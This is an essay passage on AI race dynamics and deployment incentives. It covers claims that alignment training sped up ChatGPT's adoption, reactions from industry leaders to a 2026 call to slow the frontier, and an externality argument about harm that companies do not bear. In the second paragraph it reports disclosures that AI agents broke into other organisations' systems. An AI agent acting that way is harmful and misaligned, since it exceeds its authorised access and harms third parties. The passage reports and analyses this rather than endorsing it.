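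The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Nielsen suggests that alignment work may have sped up deployment. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT much less offensive than earlier chatbots, which helped it become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped start a race among AI companies. He fears that many alignment researchers have made extinction more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. His example doesn't establish that they have, because companies might have raced anyway with systems that behaved worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also warn that techniques which work most of the time could make people careless by giving a false impression of safety.

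Conversely, people can want to slow AI development when AI looks more dangerous. In September 2026, weeks after the summer's disclosures about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement among companies on how fast to advance, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should control its pace, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned the same month and warned that AI could kill everyone.

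Others rejected a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

Zuckerberg's position would be reasonable if each company bore all the harm its systems did. But a company that knows the harm per unit is 1 and bears only half of it will deploy 2 units, as a company that underestimated the danger would. The net benefit to everyone will again be zero. Outside evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could correct a company's mistaken estimate, but they wouldn't make it bear the harm it does to others.
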